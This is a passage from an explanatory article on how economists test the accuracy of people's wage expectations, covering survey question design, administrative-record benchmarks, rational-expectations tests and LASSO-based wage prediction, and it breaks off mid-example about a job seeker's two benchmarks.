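# How researchers measure the accuracy of people's wage expectations

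## What does it mean for a wage expectation to be accurate?

A wage expectation is the wage a person tells a survey they expect to earn. Since the 1990s economists have collected these expectations from unemployed people, employees and students and compared them with what people actually earn, usually using tax, social security or employment records. Suppose that Jana, a bookkeeper in Germany who lost her job two months ago, tells an interviewer that she expects €1,500 a month after tax in her next job. Half a year later she starts work at €1,550. Bookkeepers of her age, training and work history who lost their jobs at about the same time found new ones at €1,300 on average. The interviewer also asked her what bookkeepers in her region earn. She guessed €1,700, and the published average is €1,800.

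Jana's forecast was €50 too low compared with her own later wage, but €200 too high compared with the average wage of people like her. Her guess at the published average was €100 too low, but that guess is about the market for bookkeepers, and she could have got it exactly right while misjudging her own place in that market. Economists use each of these three wages as an objective benchmark, meaning one they compute from data rather than from the person's opinion. An expectation above the benchmark counts as optimistic, and one below it counts as pessimistic.

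The most direct method is to compare people's expected wages with the wages they later earn. Manski's review *Measuring Expectations* (2004) describes how Jeff Dominitz interviewed the same Americans in 1993 and again a year later. Their expectations of weekly earnings were reasonably accurate but somewhat too high. However, a single later wage depends a good deal on luck, and someone who never finds a job has no later wage, so researchers often use the wages of comparable workers instead. *The Accuracy of Job Seekers' Wage Expectations* (Caliendo, Mahlstedt and colleagues, 2024) predicted the next wage of each of 5,376 newly unemployed people in Germany from the records of 84,617 others who had lost their jobs a little earlier. This method assumes that the earlier group faced much the same labour market, and the two groups' average wages on re-employment were very similar. It also assumes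 that job seekers do not differ from the people they are compared with in ways that they know about but that do not appear in the records.

Researchers have often checked students' answers against published wage statistics, which has the advantage that a right answer exists. Manski notes that two early studies asked undergraduates what people in various occupations or fields earned on average, but not what they themselves would earn there. A student can know the average salary of engineers exactly and still be wrong about what she will earn as an engineer.

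The accuracy of wage expectations matters to economists because models of job search, pay bargaining and study choice usually assume rational expectations, the hypothesis that forecasts are right on average given what the forecaster knows. If Jana turns down a job at €1,350, an economist who assumes that her beliefs are correct has to conclude that she can afford to wait or dislikes the work. But she may have turned it down because she overrates her prospects. An employee who underrates pay elsewhere may fail to press for a raise that the employer would have granted. Manski gives an example from education. Suppose young people ignore their own ability when they forecast the returns to schooling. A researcher who assumes that they take it into account may wrongly conclude from their choices that they do not care about those returns.

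For decades economists dealt with this problem by making assumptions, because they distrusted what people say about the future. *Using Expectations Data to Study Subjective Income Expectations* (Dominitz and Manski, 1994) instead reports a 1993 telephone survey that asked 622 Americans about the chances of different incomes. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York has asked consumers for probabilistic expectations every month since June 2013, and *Workers' Perceptions of Earnings Growth and Employment Risk* (Koşar and van der Klaauw, 2023) uses a decade of the answers on earnings.

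### What the question asks for

Caliendo and colleagues use a question that requires a single number as an answer: "What is your expected monthly net income in €?" Nearly every word affects the choice of benchmark.

A person's "expected" wage can mean more than one thing. Suppose Jana thinks she has an 80% chance of getting a job that pays €1,400 and a 20% chance of getting one that pays €1,900. Her mean expectation is €1,500 and her most likely wage is €1,400, and she could honestly give either as her expected wage. Against a benchmark of €1,500, the first answer looks perfect and the second looks pessimistic, although both come from the same belief.

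Asking for probabilities removes the ambiguity but makes the interview longer. Dominitz and Manski first asked respondents for the lowest and highest household income they thought possible in the coming year. They then named four amounts in rising order and asked for the percent chance that income would fall below each. They fitted a curve to each respondent's four answers and used it to estimate the median and spread of the income that person expected. Such answers allow a different test of accuracy. If people's probabilities are sound, about a quarter of them should end up earning less than the wage they gave a 25 percent chance of falling below. Dominitz applied this test to weekly earnings and found that people were too confident as well as too optimistic, because actual earnings varied more widely than their answers implied.

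"Net" matters because employers report pay before tax. If Jana's lookalikes earn €1,900 gross and €1,300 net, her expected €1,500 net is too high, but comparing it with gross pay would make it look far too low. Caliendo and colleagues therefore subtracted income tax and social security contributions from the recorded wages. This calculation is harder for married people than for single people, so they repeated the analysis on unmarried respondents alone and got similar results.

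Monthly pay depends on working hours as well as the hourly wage. Someone who expects to work part-time will name a low monthly figure without being pessimistic about pay, which is why the same study kept only people whose last job was full-time. Hours also affected the New York Fed's data on the lowest pay people would accept. Until 2017 it let people answer by the hour, week, month or year, and according to its *Interactive Chart Guide*, it converted the answers by assuming 40 hours a week and 52 weeks a year. An answer of $20 an hour became $41,600 a year, although someone who meant to work 25 hours a week would earn $26,000.

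The German question also assumes that the person finds work, so its benchmark must come only from people who did. The New York Fed's *Questionnaire for SCE Labor Market Survey* (SCE stands for Survey of Consumer Expectations) includes a question without this assumption, about annual earnings four months from now, with a box to tick for anyone who expects to be out of work and earn nothing. Answers to the two types of question can differ widely. If Jana sees a 60 percent chance of having a job by then, her €1,500 falls to an average of €900 once she counts the chance of earning nothing.

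Another question in the same questionnaire is about the average salary of the job offers a person may receive over the next four months. Only people who see some chance of an offer answer it, and the question includes a reminder that an offer is not necessarily a job they will take. An accurate forecast therefore matches the average of all offers, including those the person refuses. If someone receives offers of €1,200, €1,300 and €1,700 and takes the last, a forecast of €1,400 is exactly right, even though the person's wage is €1,700.

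Students' wage expectations are conditional on a course of study. In *Eliciting Student Expectations of the Returns to Schooling* (Dominitz and Manski, 1994), high school students and undergraduates gave probabilities for their earnings under different levels of schooling. The high school students had to imagine stopping after their diploma and then finishing college. The questions deliberately gave no reason why either might happen, because Dominitz and Manski wanted to know what a particular student would earn with a degree, not what she would earn if she turned out to be the kind of person who gets one. Manski admits some doubt about whether the students understood this distinction. The distinction also matters for the benchmark, since the average pay of graduates describes people who chose to become graduates.

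### The wage people expect and the wage they would accept

Surveys often ask for a reservation wage, the lowest wage at which a person would accept a job, and readers can easily mistake it for a forecast. The New York Fed asks all respondents for theirs, including people who have jobs and people who are not looking for one. *An Update on the Reservation Wages in the SCE Labor Market Survey* (2024), a post on the bank's Liberty Street Economics blog, reports an average answer of $81,147 in July 2024. In the same month, the average salary that people expected from job offers was $65,272, according to investingLive's *US job seekers rise to highest since 2014 in NY Fed survey* (2024).

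The least that people would accept was nearly $16,000 above what they expected to be offered. This is partly because different people answered the two questions. Also, an employee with a good salary may expect ordinary offers but need an exceptional one to move. An unemployed person's minimum is normally below the offer they expect. Jana, for example, might accept anything from €1,250 upwards while expecting €1,500.

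A reservation wage is the lowest wage at which a person would accept a job, so a later wage cannot prove it right or wrong as it can a forecast. The New York Fed's *SCE Labor Market Survey* (2026) reported a record average reservation wage of $88,387 in July 2026. This is not evidence that Americans had become more hopeful about pay. In the same round, the average chance respondents gave themselves of receiving any job offer within four months fell to 18.0 percent, the lowest since March 2021.

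### Why researchers prefer records

Administrative data are the records of tax, social security and employment offices, to which employers report wages. Linked data join a person's survey answers to that person's records. Caliendo and colleagues could link about 87 percent of the people in their survey.

Researchers can instead ask people what they earn, but many will not answer. Of the 622 Americans in the 1993 survey, 390 (63 percent) answered the questions about their household's income over the past year. Slightly more (437) gave usable answers about the year to come. Those who do answer may be wrong, and their mistakes can make their forecasts look more accurate than they are. A man who habitually confuses gross and net pay will do so both when he predicts his wage and when he reports it, so the two figures will match. His employer's payroll report does not contain that error. Records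 also cover far more people than a survey can reach, and a researcher needs a large pool to find enough people much like Jana to average their wages.

### The arithmetic of the comparison

Four tools come up again and again in this literature. Write S for the wage a person expects and O for the benchmark.

Economists usually measure the gap between an expected wage, S, and the benchmark, O, as the difference in natural logarithms, ln S − ln O, because the result is close to a percentage. For Jana and her lookalikes, ln 1,500 − ln 1,300 is 0.143, or roughly 14 percent, while the exact excess is 15.4 percent. The approximation worsens as the gap grows, and a log difference of 0.40 corresponds to an excess of 49 percent. Log differences also treat overestimates and underestimates by the same factor equally. Expecting double the benchmark gives +0.69 and expecting half of it gives −0.69, whereas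 percentages would give +100 and −50.

The average log difference between expected and benchmark wages can differ from the percentage gap between their averages. Suppose two people both have a benchmark of €1,200, and one expects €1,000 while the other expects €2,000. Their average expectation is €1,500, which is 25 percent too high. The log differences are −0.18 and +0.51, which average 0.16, because the high expectation raises the average less in logs than in euros. In the German study, job seekers expected €1,407 on average against a benchmark of €1,173, a ratio of 1.20, while the mean log difference was 0.17. A log difference of 0.17 is an excess of 18.5 percent, which accounts for part of the discrepancy. The rest arises because the expectations are more unequal than the benchmarks. Both measures are valid, but comparing two studies requires knowing which one each study reports.

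A regression line is the straight line that best fits a plot of each person's expected wage (S) against their benchmark wage (O). Suppose the line is S = 600 + 0.6 × O. People with a benchmark of €1,000 then expect €1,200 on average, people with €1,500 expect €1,500, and people with €2,000 expect €1,800. The slope, 0.6, means that when the benchmark is €100 higher, expectations are on average only €60 higher. The intercept, 600, is the height of the line at a benchmark of zero, where there is nobody, so it doesn't measure average optimism unless the slope is one. If S = 100 + O, for example, people at every benchmark level expect €100 too much on average. With a slope of one and an intercept of zero, expectations are right on average at each level of the benchmark, though individuals may still expect far too much or too little.

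**R²** is the share of the variation in one quantity that a prediction explains. Suppose four workers earn €1,000, €1,200, €1,600 and €1,800, and a researcher predicts €1,100 for the first two and €1,700 for the others. The squared distances of the four wages from their mean of €1,400 add up to 400,000. The squared errors of the predictions add up to 40,000, a tenth as much, so R² is 0.9. Actual wages are much harder to predict. The German benchmarks reached 0.48 to 0.53 among people whose wages were not used to build them. At an R² of 0.5, the typical error is still about 70 percent of what it would be if the researcher predicted the average wage for everyone.

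Measurement error makes people look wrong more often than they are, even when it leaves the average unchanged. Recorded beliefs, wages and benchmarks all contain random noise, for example because a respondent rounds to the nearest hundred or an interviewer mistypes a digit. Suppose two people both expect €1,400, exactly what the benchmark predicts, but their answers are recorded as €1,300 and €1,500. The average is still right, but a researcher who counts optimists and pessimists will find one of each.

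## Why not compare each person's forecast with what they later earn?

Jana expected to earn €1,500 a month and later earned €1,550. A researcher with both figures could record an error of €50. This own-outcome test requires neither comparable workers nor a statistical model of wages. If expectations are rational, errors average zero at every forecast level, so people who expected €1,500 earn €1,500 on average, and people who expected €2,000 earn €2,000 on average.

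Caliendo and colleagues could have relied on comparing each person's forecast with their later earnings, because they had linked their respondents to employers' wage reports. Instead, they compared the forecasts with the predicted wages of comparable workers. A small example shows why.

### Ten job seekers

Suppose ten job seekers have the same prospects. People like them earn €1,400 a month on average when they find work, though any one of them may earn €200 more or less. Eight of the ten expect exactly €1,400. The other two expect €1,900 and turn down every offer. A year later, a researcher looks up their wages.

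| Number of job seekers | Expected wage | Average for people like them | Wage a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | €1,400 | €1,400 | €1,600 |
| 4 | €1,400 | €1,400 | €1,200 |
| 2 | €1,900 | €1,400 | none |

The eight people who judged their prospects correctly all look wrong. Luck alone makes four seem too pessimistic and four too optimistic, by €200 each. The two people who misjudged their prospects have no wage, so they drop out of the comparison. The ten forecasts average €1,500, which is €100 too high. But the eight people with wages both expected and earned €1,400 on average, so the group looks perfectly accurate.

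With eight thousand forecasters instead of eight, good and bad luck cancel almost exactly in the average, although the researcher still cannot tell which individuals misjudged. In *Subjective Earnings Risk*, Caplin, Gregory and colleagues (2023) linked survey answers to administrative data and found that, when aggregated appropriately, people's expectations about earnings growth and job changes matched what happened. They also found that people saw less risk in their earnings than the records alone would imply, because people expect different rates of growth and so anticipate some of the changes that look like luck in the records.

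A bigger sample would still lack wages for the people who found no job. In the German data, people who were more optimistic about their wages were less likely to find a job, so the missing wages belong disproportionately to optimists. Economists who study lifetime earnings face a similar problem because they see pay only in the jobs people took. In *Subjective Earnings and Employment Dynamics*, Arellano, Attanasio and colleagues (2026) get around it by using people's beliefs about the offers they might receive and their chances of accepting them.

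A larger sample doesn't help either when something unexpected happens to everyone at once. If a recession cuts all wages by 10 percent, the eight people in the example earn €1,260 on average, and their forecasts look €140 too high even though they were sound when made. The forecasts of eight thousand people would look just as wrong. Caliendo and colleagues faced this risk because their respondents lost their jobs between June 2007 and May 2008, shortly before the worst of the financial crisis.

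The forecast can also change the outcome. Suppose one of the two optimists holds out for ten months and gets €1,800. His forecast of €1,900 looks nearly right, although people like him average €1,400. Holding out cost him €14,000 in wages at that average, before subtracting any benefits he received, and he needs 35 months at an extra €400 a month to earn it back. A pessimist who takes the first job at €1,200 because she expects nothing better likewise makes her own forecast look right. Caliendo and colleagues found that more optimistic job seekers earned more once they found work, which could reflect either holding out or better prospects than the records show.

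### Forecasts in the form of probabilities

Comparing people's forecasts with their later earnings is more informative when they give probabilities for a range of possible wages, because the researcher can then check whether luck affected their wages as much as they expected. *Earnings Expectations, Revisions, And Realizations* (Dominitz, 1998) used answers of this kind. Respondents were asked in spring 1993, and again that autumn, about their weekly earnings in spring 1994.

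If people's forecasts are accurate, about a quarter of them should earn less than the wage they thought they had a 25 percent chance of falling below. Manski explains that the same rule holds for every other percentage, which lets researchers distinguish optimism from overconfidence. If 120 of 200 respondents fall below their own 50 percent mark, instead of the expected 100, the group was too optimistic. If 70 fall below their 25 percent mark and another 70 rise above their 75 percent mark, instead of 50 each, the group was too confident. Each person still supplies only one wage, but a low wage doesn't count as a mistake unless low wages are more common than people forecast.

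Dominitz found mild forms of both errors, but he judged the answers valid enough to encourage their use in future surveys. The comparison assumes that no common shock affected everyone's earnings. He compared forecasts with earnings in a single spring, so a poor season for pay could have produced some of the apparent optimism.

### Truck drivers who forecast every week

The problem of the single draw disappears when the same person makes the same kind of forecast many times. In *Worker overconfidence*, Hoffman and Burks (2020) followed 895 newly trained drivers at a large American long-distance trucking firm. Every week for up to two years, drivers were asked on the truck's computer how many paid miles they expected to run in the next pay week. They earned a set rate per mile, so a forecast of miles was close to a forecast of pay, and the firm recorded the miles. The researchers told the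 drivers repeatedly that the firm would never see their answers.

Over the whole period, drivers forecast an average of 2,323 miles a week and drove an average of 1,908. Early on they overpredicted by roughly 500 miles, about a quarter of average output. After 100 weeks they still overpredicted by 150 to 200 miles.

The drivers learned slowly, closing only 60 to 70 percent of the gap between their forecasts and their actual miles in two years. If a driver's weekly miles vary around his long-run average with a standard deviation (typical distance from the average) of 700 miles, the mean of 25 weeks has a standard deviation of 700/√25, or 140 miles. A driver who simply averaged his past weeks would therefore know his long-run average fairly well after six months. The drivers did respond to experience, since their forecasts rose when their own past average rose. But Hoffman and Burks estimate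 that they learned much more slowly than Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, would prescribe. Nobody told the drivers how their earlier forecasts had turned out, and such feedback might have sped up their learning.

The weekly data also show how much a single outcome can mislead. Drivers overpredicted in 65 percent of the weeks and underpredicted in the other 35 percent, because weather, traffic and slow unloading change the weekly total a lot. A researcher who checked only one week per driver would have counted about a third of them as pessimists. A common shock, such as a slump in freight, could make all the drivers look too hopeful for a month or two, but it probably doesn't explain two years of overprediction, because the drivers would have had to keep failing to anticipate it.

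One remaining doubt is whether the drivers who answered were typical of all the drivers. Drivers answered only 28 percent of the weekly questions, and 38 percent of drivers never answered any. When Hoffman and Burks dropped the drivers who never answered, the pattern stayed broadly the same. Weighting the answers to match the characteristics of all the drivers made little difference to their main estimates.

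Drivers who forecast 100 more miles than others were about 6 percent less likely to quit, so those still at the firm after two years may be the more optimistic ones. That would make learning look slower than it was. Hoffman and Burks repeated the comparison using only drivers who stayed at least 75 weeks and found similar overprediction.

Finally, the drivers may have reported a target, or the miles they would run if everything went well, instead of what they expected. To check this, the researchers randomly offered some of 272 drivers at a second trucking firm up to $10 a week for accurate forecasts, and later offered some of them up to $50. Neither offer changed the forecasts by a statistically significant amount, but the estimates are imprecise. For the $10 offer, they are compatible with a change between a drop of 131 miles and a rise of 66, while drivers at that firm overpredicted by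 250 miles on average. Payment might therefore have removed up to about half of the error, but the researchers could reject that it removed all of it.

### A test that needs no link between forecasts and outcomes

Few workers have a new outcome to measure every week, and surveys often lose people between interviews. Researchers can instead compare one group's forecasts with the later experience of another group from the same population. Manski describes making such a comparison with Dominitz, using about 1,000 American workers interviewed in 1994 and a new sample of similar size in 1995. On average, people's estimates of their chance of lacking health insurance closely matched the later rate, but they greatly overestimated their risk of burglary. Men put that risk at 16 percent on average, while 5 percent of the men interviewed a year later reported a burglary.

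Comparing averages detects only errors that don't cancel out. If half of a group expects €300 too much and the other half €300 too little, the average forecast still matches the average wage. In *Rationalizing Rational Expectations*, D'Haultfoeuille, Gaillac and Maurel (2020) devised a test that also uses the spread of forecasts and later wages. Under rational expectations, a person's later wage equals the forecast plus a surprise that averages zero whatever the forecast was. The distribution of later wages must therefore be a mean-preserving spread of the distribution of forecasts, meaning that it has the same mean but is more dispersed.

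Write F(t) for the share of people whose later wage is at most t, and G(t) for the share whose forecast is at most t. Rational expectations then require equal means and

Δ(y) = ∫₀ʸ [F(t) − G(t)] dt ≥ 0 for every wage y.

The integral of F up to y is the average amount by which wages fall short of y, counting zero for anyone who earns more than y. For example, someone who earns €1,200 counts towards F(t) at every t from €1,200 upwards, and so adds y − 1,200 to the total when y is above €1,200. The condition is that, for every threshold y, wages fall short of y by at least as much on average as forecasts do.

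The eight sound forecasters from the earlier example satisfy this condition. All of them expected €1,400, and half earned €1,200 and half €1,600. At a threshold of €1,400, the forecasts have no shortfall, while the wages fall short by €200 for half the group, an average of €100. At €1,500, the average shortfall is €100 for the forecasts and €150 for the wages. At €1,700, it is €300 for both. Good and bad luck do not cancel when the threshold is near the forecast, because bad luck adds its full €200 to a person's shortfall, while good luck can only reduce the shortfall to zero.

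Suppose three people expect €1,000, €1,400 and €1,800 and all earn €1,400. The means agree, but the average shortfall below a threshold of €1,400 is €133 for the forecasts and zero for the wages. Δ is negative, so the three cannot all have had rational expectations, because a forecast of €1,000 cannot be the average of wages that are all higher.

The converse is harder to prove. Using a theorem that Volker Strassen published in 1965, D'Haultfoeuille and colleagues show that whenever both conditions hold, forecasts can be paired with wages so that every forecast is correct on average. Two separate samples therefore contain no further evidence against rational expectations. But that pairing may not be the true one. If one person expects €1,000 and earns €2,000 while another expects €2,000 and earns €1,000, the distributions of forecasts and wages are identical, so the forecasts pass the test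 even though both are wrong.

Passing the test is therefore weak evidence of accuracy, and luck can hide a good deal of misjudgement. When misjudgements and surprises in earnings are both normally distributed, the test detects a problem only if the misjudgements vary more than the surprises.

Noise in recorded forecasts can make them look too dispersed when researchers compare the distributions of forecasts and wages. D'Haultfoeuille and colleagues prove that this cannot make the test wrongly reject rational expectations as long as the noise in forecasts is no more spread out than the surprises in wages and the noise in recorded wages combined. The own-outcome test checks whether wages rise by €1 on average for each extra €1 of forecast. Any random noise in the forecasts pulls that figure below €1, even if everybody's expectations are rational.

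Suppose a common shock, such as a good year, raises everyone's pay by the same unforeseen percentage. The researchers estimate that percentage from the ratio of average earnings to average forecasts, divide all earnings by the ratio, and then test only the condition on Δ. After this correction, the test can't detect optimism that everyone shares, because it affects the ratio in the same way as a bad year. The correction also requires the shock to take a simple form. The researchers prove that no useful test of this kind exists if shocks can affect people in sufficiently flexible ways.

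### Are Americans' earnings forecasts rational?

D'Haultfoeuille and colleagues applied the test to the New York Fed's survey. In March and July 2015, respondents with jobs predicted what their annual earnings would be in four months. The researchers compared these predictions with the current annual earnings that working respondents reported in July and November 2015. To limit the influence of very high figures, they capped the top 5 percent of each distribution.

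| | Answers | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected annual earnings | 1,565 | $50,592 | $40,889 |
| Actual annual earnings | 1,428 | $52,354 | $38,634 |

Expected earnings were 3.4 percent lower than actual earnings on average, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Forecasts varied more than earnings, although rational expectations require the opposite. This difference is weak evidence by itself, because a separate test of the variances did not come close to rejecting rational expectations. The full test, which checks every threshold, did reject rational expectations. D'Haultfoeuille and colleagues infer that the distributions of forecasts and earnings differ mainly in features other than their mean and variance.

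Results vary by group. In the next table, the p-value is the probability of a departure at least as large as the observed one if expectations were rational. Economists usually reject rationality when the p-value is below 0.05. Unlike the test of means, the full test allows for common shocks.

| Group | Forecast minus earnings | p-value, test of means | p-value, full test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −3.4% | 0.23 | below 0.001 |
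| Women | −5.9% | 0.13 | below 0.001 |
| Men | −2.5% | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| College degree | +0.1% | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| No college degree | −9.3% | 0.04 | 0.013 |
| Up to 6 months in the job | −10.5% | 0.24 | below 0.001 |
| More than 6 months in the job | −0.7% | 0.81 | 0.09 |

The researchers also rejected rational expectations for both white and minority respondents, and for both high scorers and low scorers on a short numeracy test. They could not reject rational expectations for men or for college graduates. A shortage of data does not explain the result for graduates, who gave more than twice as many answers as people without a degree.

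The researchers had both a forecast and a later earnings report for 768 people, so they could also compare each person's forecast with what that person later earned. Earnings rose by about 95 cents for each extra dollar of forecast, a statistically significant difference from a full dollar. But people with perfectly rational expectations would produce the same figure if the random error in their reported forecasts had a variance only one-twentieth that of their true forecasts. The 768 were also a selected group, because people who expected to earn more were less likely to drop out of the survey. Each extra $10,000 of expected earnings lowered the odds of dropping out by about 6 percent.

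The unlinked test has a selection problem of its own. The forecast question does not assume that people will still have a job, while the earnings figures come only from people in work. A respondent who allowed for the risk of losing her job would therefore look too pessimistic if she kept it. People who are new in a job or have no degree may have more reason to allow for this risk, so the mismatch could explain some of the evidence against rational expectations in those groups.

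## How is a benchmark wage built from administrative records?

Economists average the later wages of many similar people, because a single later wage depends so much on luck. It is hard to decide who counts as similar. Caliendo and colleagues used a regression with hundreds of predictors to estimate what each unemployed German in their sample could expect to earn. Altmann, Mahlstedt and colleagues (2026), in *Wage Expectations and Job Search*, sorted past Danish job seekers into thousands of small groups and took each group's average wage. Both methods turn official wage records into one figure per respondent, but they can give the same person quite different figures.

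### Where the German wages come from

German employers report the pay of every employee covered by social security at least once a year. Dividing that pay by the number of calendar days it covers gives a gross daily wage. According to the manual for the data, *IZA/IAB Linked Evaluation Dataset 1993-2010* (Eberle, Mahlstedt and Schmucker, 2017), employers report pay only up to the ceiling for pension contributions, so most very high earners appear to earn the same amount. The records also leave out civil servants and self-employed people, so a job seeker who starts a business cannot contribute to anyone's benchmark.

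The survey and the larger set of records both cover people who had newly become unemployed. For the survey, the employment agency's research institute selected everyone whose birthday fell on one of 34 days spread across the year, about 9 percent of the newly unemployed. The larger set is a random 4.7 percent of everyone who became unemployed between 2001 and 2008. To protect respondents' privacy, the institute made the records linked to the survey less detailed. For example, they give work history before unemployment as yearly totals and local unemployment rates in eight bands. Caliendo and colleagues could use only predictors that were available in the same form in both sets of records, so the benchmark is no more detailed than the linked records.

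### Whose wages count

The benchmark is based on 84,617 people who became unemployed between January 2005 and May 2007, before any of the survey respondents did, so it includes no respondent's wage. If it had included their wages, optimists who held out for better pay would have raised the benchmark and looked more realistic than they were.

To make the sample resemble the respondents, the researchers kept only people who were eligible for unemployment insurance, had held an unsubsidised full-time job for at least three months, and had not found regular work within three months of losing it. They added the last condition because the first interview took place about three months into unemployment, and interviewers put the wage question only to people who were still looking for work.

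The benchmark is an estimate of the first monthly salary that a person like the respondent earns if they find a regular job within 24 months of becoming unemployed.

### 717 predictors

The researchers started with fewer than fifty facts about each person, all fixed by the time the person became unemployed. Some cover age, sex, schooling, family, citizenship, the wage in the last job, whether the person quit it, and the local unemployment rate. Most describe the person's work history over the previous ten years: months employed, months unemployed, months in training or other job programmes, number of employers and pay level.

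The researchers turned these facts into 717 predictors in three ways. They split each categorical variable, such as the calendar month in which someone became unemployed, into a set of yes-or-no variables. They added the square and cube of every continuous variable, so that an extra year of age can matter more at 25 than at 45. They also multiplied every variable by sex, age, upper secondary schooling, residence in East Germany and the last wage. Multiplying the last wage by sex, for example, allows the link between old and new pay to differ between men and women.

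The list doesn't include occupation or industry, so a bookkeeper like Jana and a warehouse worker with the same personal details, last wage and work history would get the same benchmark. The last wage probably captures much of the difference between well-paid and badly paid trades, but not the prospects of a trade in decline.

### How the LASSO limits overfitting

An ordinary regression chooses the coefficients that make its squared errors as small as possible in the data used to fit it. With 717 predictors, it also fits chance patterns. If a few East German fathers who lost their jobs in March happened to find very good new ones, the regression would predict higher wages for others like them. This is called overfitting, and it makes predictions for new people worse.

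The LASSO reduces overfitting by adding a charge for every coefficient. Ahrens, Hansen and Schaffer (2020), in *lassopack*, describe the software that the German team used. For n people and 717 predictors, the LASSO chooses the coefficients b that minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + (λ/n) Σⱼ |bⱼ|, where ŷᵢ = b₀ + b₁xᵢ₁ + … + b₇₁₇xᵢ,₇₁₇.

Here yᵢ is person i's actual wage, ŷᵢ is the predicted wage and xᵢⱼ is person i's value on predictor j. The first term is the average squared error. The second is the penalty, which is λ/n times the sum of the absolute values of all the coefficients except b₀. The result is an ordinary regression if λ is zero, but if λ is very large, these coefficients are all zero and everyone's predicted wage is the overall average.

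Suppose a researcher has 1,000 past job seekers and two uncorrelated predictors, the last wage and the number of past employers, both rescaled to have a standard deviation of one. In an ordinary regression, the predicted new wage rises by €80 for each standard deviation of the last wage and by €15 for each standard deviation of past employers. If λ is 40,000, the LASSO moves each coefficient towards zero by λ/2n, or €20, and stops at zero. The coefficient on the last wage falls to €60, and the one on past employers falls to zero. Keeping the second coefficient at €15 would lower the average squared error by 15², or 225, but it would add λ/n × 15, or 600, to the penalty.

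The rescaling is necessary because the size of a coefficient depends on the variable's unit. If the researcher measured the last wage in cents, its coefficient would be a hundredth as large, and the penalty would barely affect it.

The coefficient of €60 is deliberately too small. Smaller coefficients vary less from one sample to another, and this gain in stability can outweigh the error from making them too small. They also move predictions towards the average, so the benchmark is slightly too low for people with very good prospects and slightly too high for people with very bad prospects.

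### Five-fold cross-validation

The penalty should be heavy enough to remove accidents and light enough to keep real patterns. Caliendo and colleagues tried seven values of λ, from 0.001 to 1,000, each ten times the one before, and chose among them by cross-validation:

1. Divide the people in the training data into five groups of about equal size.
2. Choose a value of λ and fit the LASSO to four of the groups.
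3. Predict the wages of the fifth group and calculate the average squared error.
4. Repeat until each group has been the one left out, and average the five errors.
5. Do the same for every other value of λ, and keep the value with the smallest average error.

Seven values and five groups require 35 regressions. The procedure resembles the real task because nobody's wage affects the coefficients used to predict it. Ahrens and colleagues point out that the rescaling must also exclude the left-out group, because standardising the predictors once on everybody's data lets that group influence the fit.

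The German team's final model kept 66 percent of the predictors, or about 470. That may be more than it needed, since Ahrens and colleagues report that cross-validation tends to select too many, but the extra predictors do little harm when only the prediction matters. The predictors that were dropped may still be relevant to wages, because when several predictors carry much the same information, as months employed and months unemployed do, the LASSO typically keeps one and drops the rest.

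### From gross to net

The model predicts gross pay, so the researchers converted each prediction to net pay using the 2008 social security and wage tax rates, allowing for marital status, children, age and residence in East or West Germany. Wage tax is the amount the employer withholds each month, which can differ from the tax a person finally owes after filing a return. The researchers used it because they had no data on individual deductions and reasoned that people who name a net wage are probably thinking of their payslip.

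After-tax wages are harder to calculate for married people because German couples can choose how to be taxed. Both partners can choose tax class IV, which gives each the standard exemption. Or the higher earner can take class III, with twice the exemption, and the other partner class V, in which tax starts at lower earnings. The records do not include the tax class, but they include the unemployment benefit, which is generally 60 percent of previous pay after tax and contributions. The researchers calculated each married person's benefit under each class and chose the class that gave the result closest to the actual benefit.

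Suppose a married man earned €2,000 gross and paid €400 in contributions. The tax figures here are invented.

| Tax class | Tax | Pay after deductions | Benefit at 60 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| III | €20 | €1,580 | €948 |
| IV | €220 | €1,380 | €828 |
| V | €500 | €1,100 | €660 |

If his actual benefit was €835, he was almost certainly in class IV. If the model predicts that he will earn €2,000 again, his net benchmark is €1,380. It would be €200 higher in class III and €280 lower in class V. Errors of this size would matter, because the average gap between expectations and benchmarks in the study was €234. The inferred classes look plausible. For example, women are in class V more often than men, as in Germany as a whole. But a couple can change classes when one partner starts a new job, and the old benefit would not reflect the change.

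Taxing a predicted gross wage also gives a slightly different result from averaging people's net wages. Suppose that tax is 30 percent of everything above €1,000, and that two similar people earn €800 and €2,200 before tax. Their net wages are €800 and €1,840, an average of €1,320. Their average gross wage is €1,500, which leaves €1,350 after tax. With a progressive tax, predicting the gross wage first and then taxing it makes the benchmark a little too high, so people look a little less optimistic than they are.

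### Averages for small groups in Denmark

Altmann and colleagues needed a benchmark that they could show to people, because they planned to tell a random half of some 9,000 unemployed Danes what comparable workers had earned. They described each person by seven characteristics:

| Characteristic | Categories |
|---|---|
| Age | 3 |
| Sex | 2 |
| Education | 3 |
| Months unemployed | 7 |
| Last monthly salary, and whether the job was full-time or part-time | 16 (10 full-time, 6 part-time) |
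| Industry of the last job | 7 |

Each combination of categories is a cell, which gives 3 × 2 × 3 × 7 × 16 × 7 = 14,112 cells. One cell contains women aged 36 to 50 with a university degree who had been unemployed for four to six months and whose last job was full-time, in manufacturing, and paid 34,000 to 38,000 kroner a month. The benchmark for each cell is the average monthly wage, before tax and without pension contributions, of the people in it who found work between 2013 and 2022.

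Altmann and colleagues dropped every cell with fewer than 30 past job seekers. They set this minimum for ethical reasons, because they were going to give the figures to people looking for work. The remaining 7,362 cells are barely half of the total, but they cover 95.5 percent of the people who found work, because the dropped cells were nearly empty. The register contains about 1.4 million cases, so the remaining cells hold roughly 190 people each on average. The minimum also limits the effect of chance. If wages in a cell have a standard deviation of 8,000 kroner, the average of 30 wages is typically off by 8,000/√30, or about 1,460 kroner, which is 5 percent of a wage of 30,000. With 190 people, the typical error is 580 kroner.

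### One job seeker, two benchmarks

Suppose Karl earned €1,850 a month gross in his last job and had worked for only four of the twelve months before he became unemployed. A researcher who uses cells puts him in a cell with 30 past job seekers of the same sex, age group, education, industry and length of unemployment, whose last wage was between €1,800 and €2,200. On average, these 30 people had earned €2,000 and had worked for nine of the twelve months before they became unemployed. Their new jobs paid €1,580 on average, so Karl's benchmark is €1,580.

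Another researcher fits a LASSO to the records of all past job seekers. For people of Karl's sex, age and education, the result is

new wage = 600 + 0.4 × last wage + 20 × months worked in the past year.

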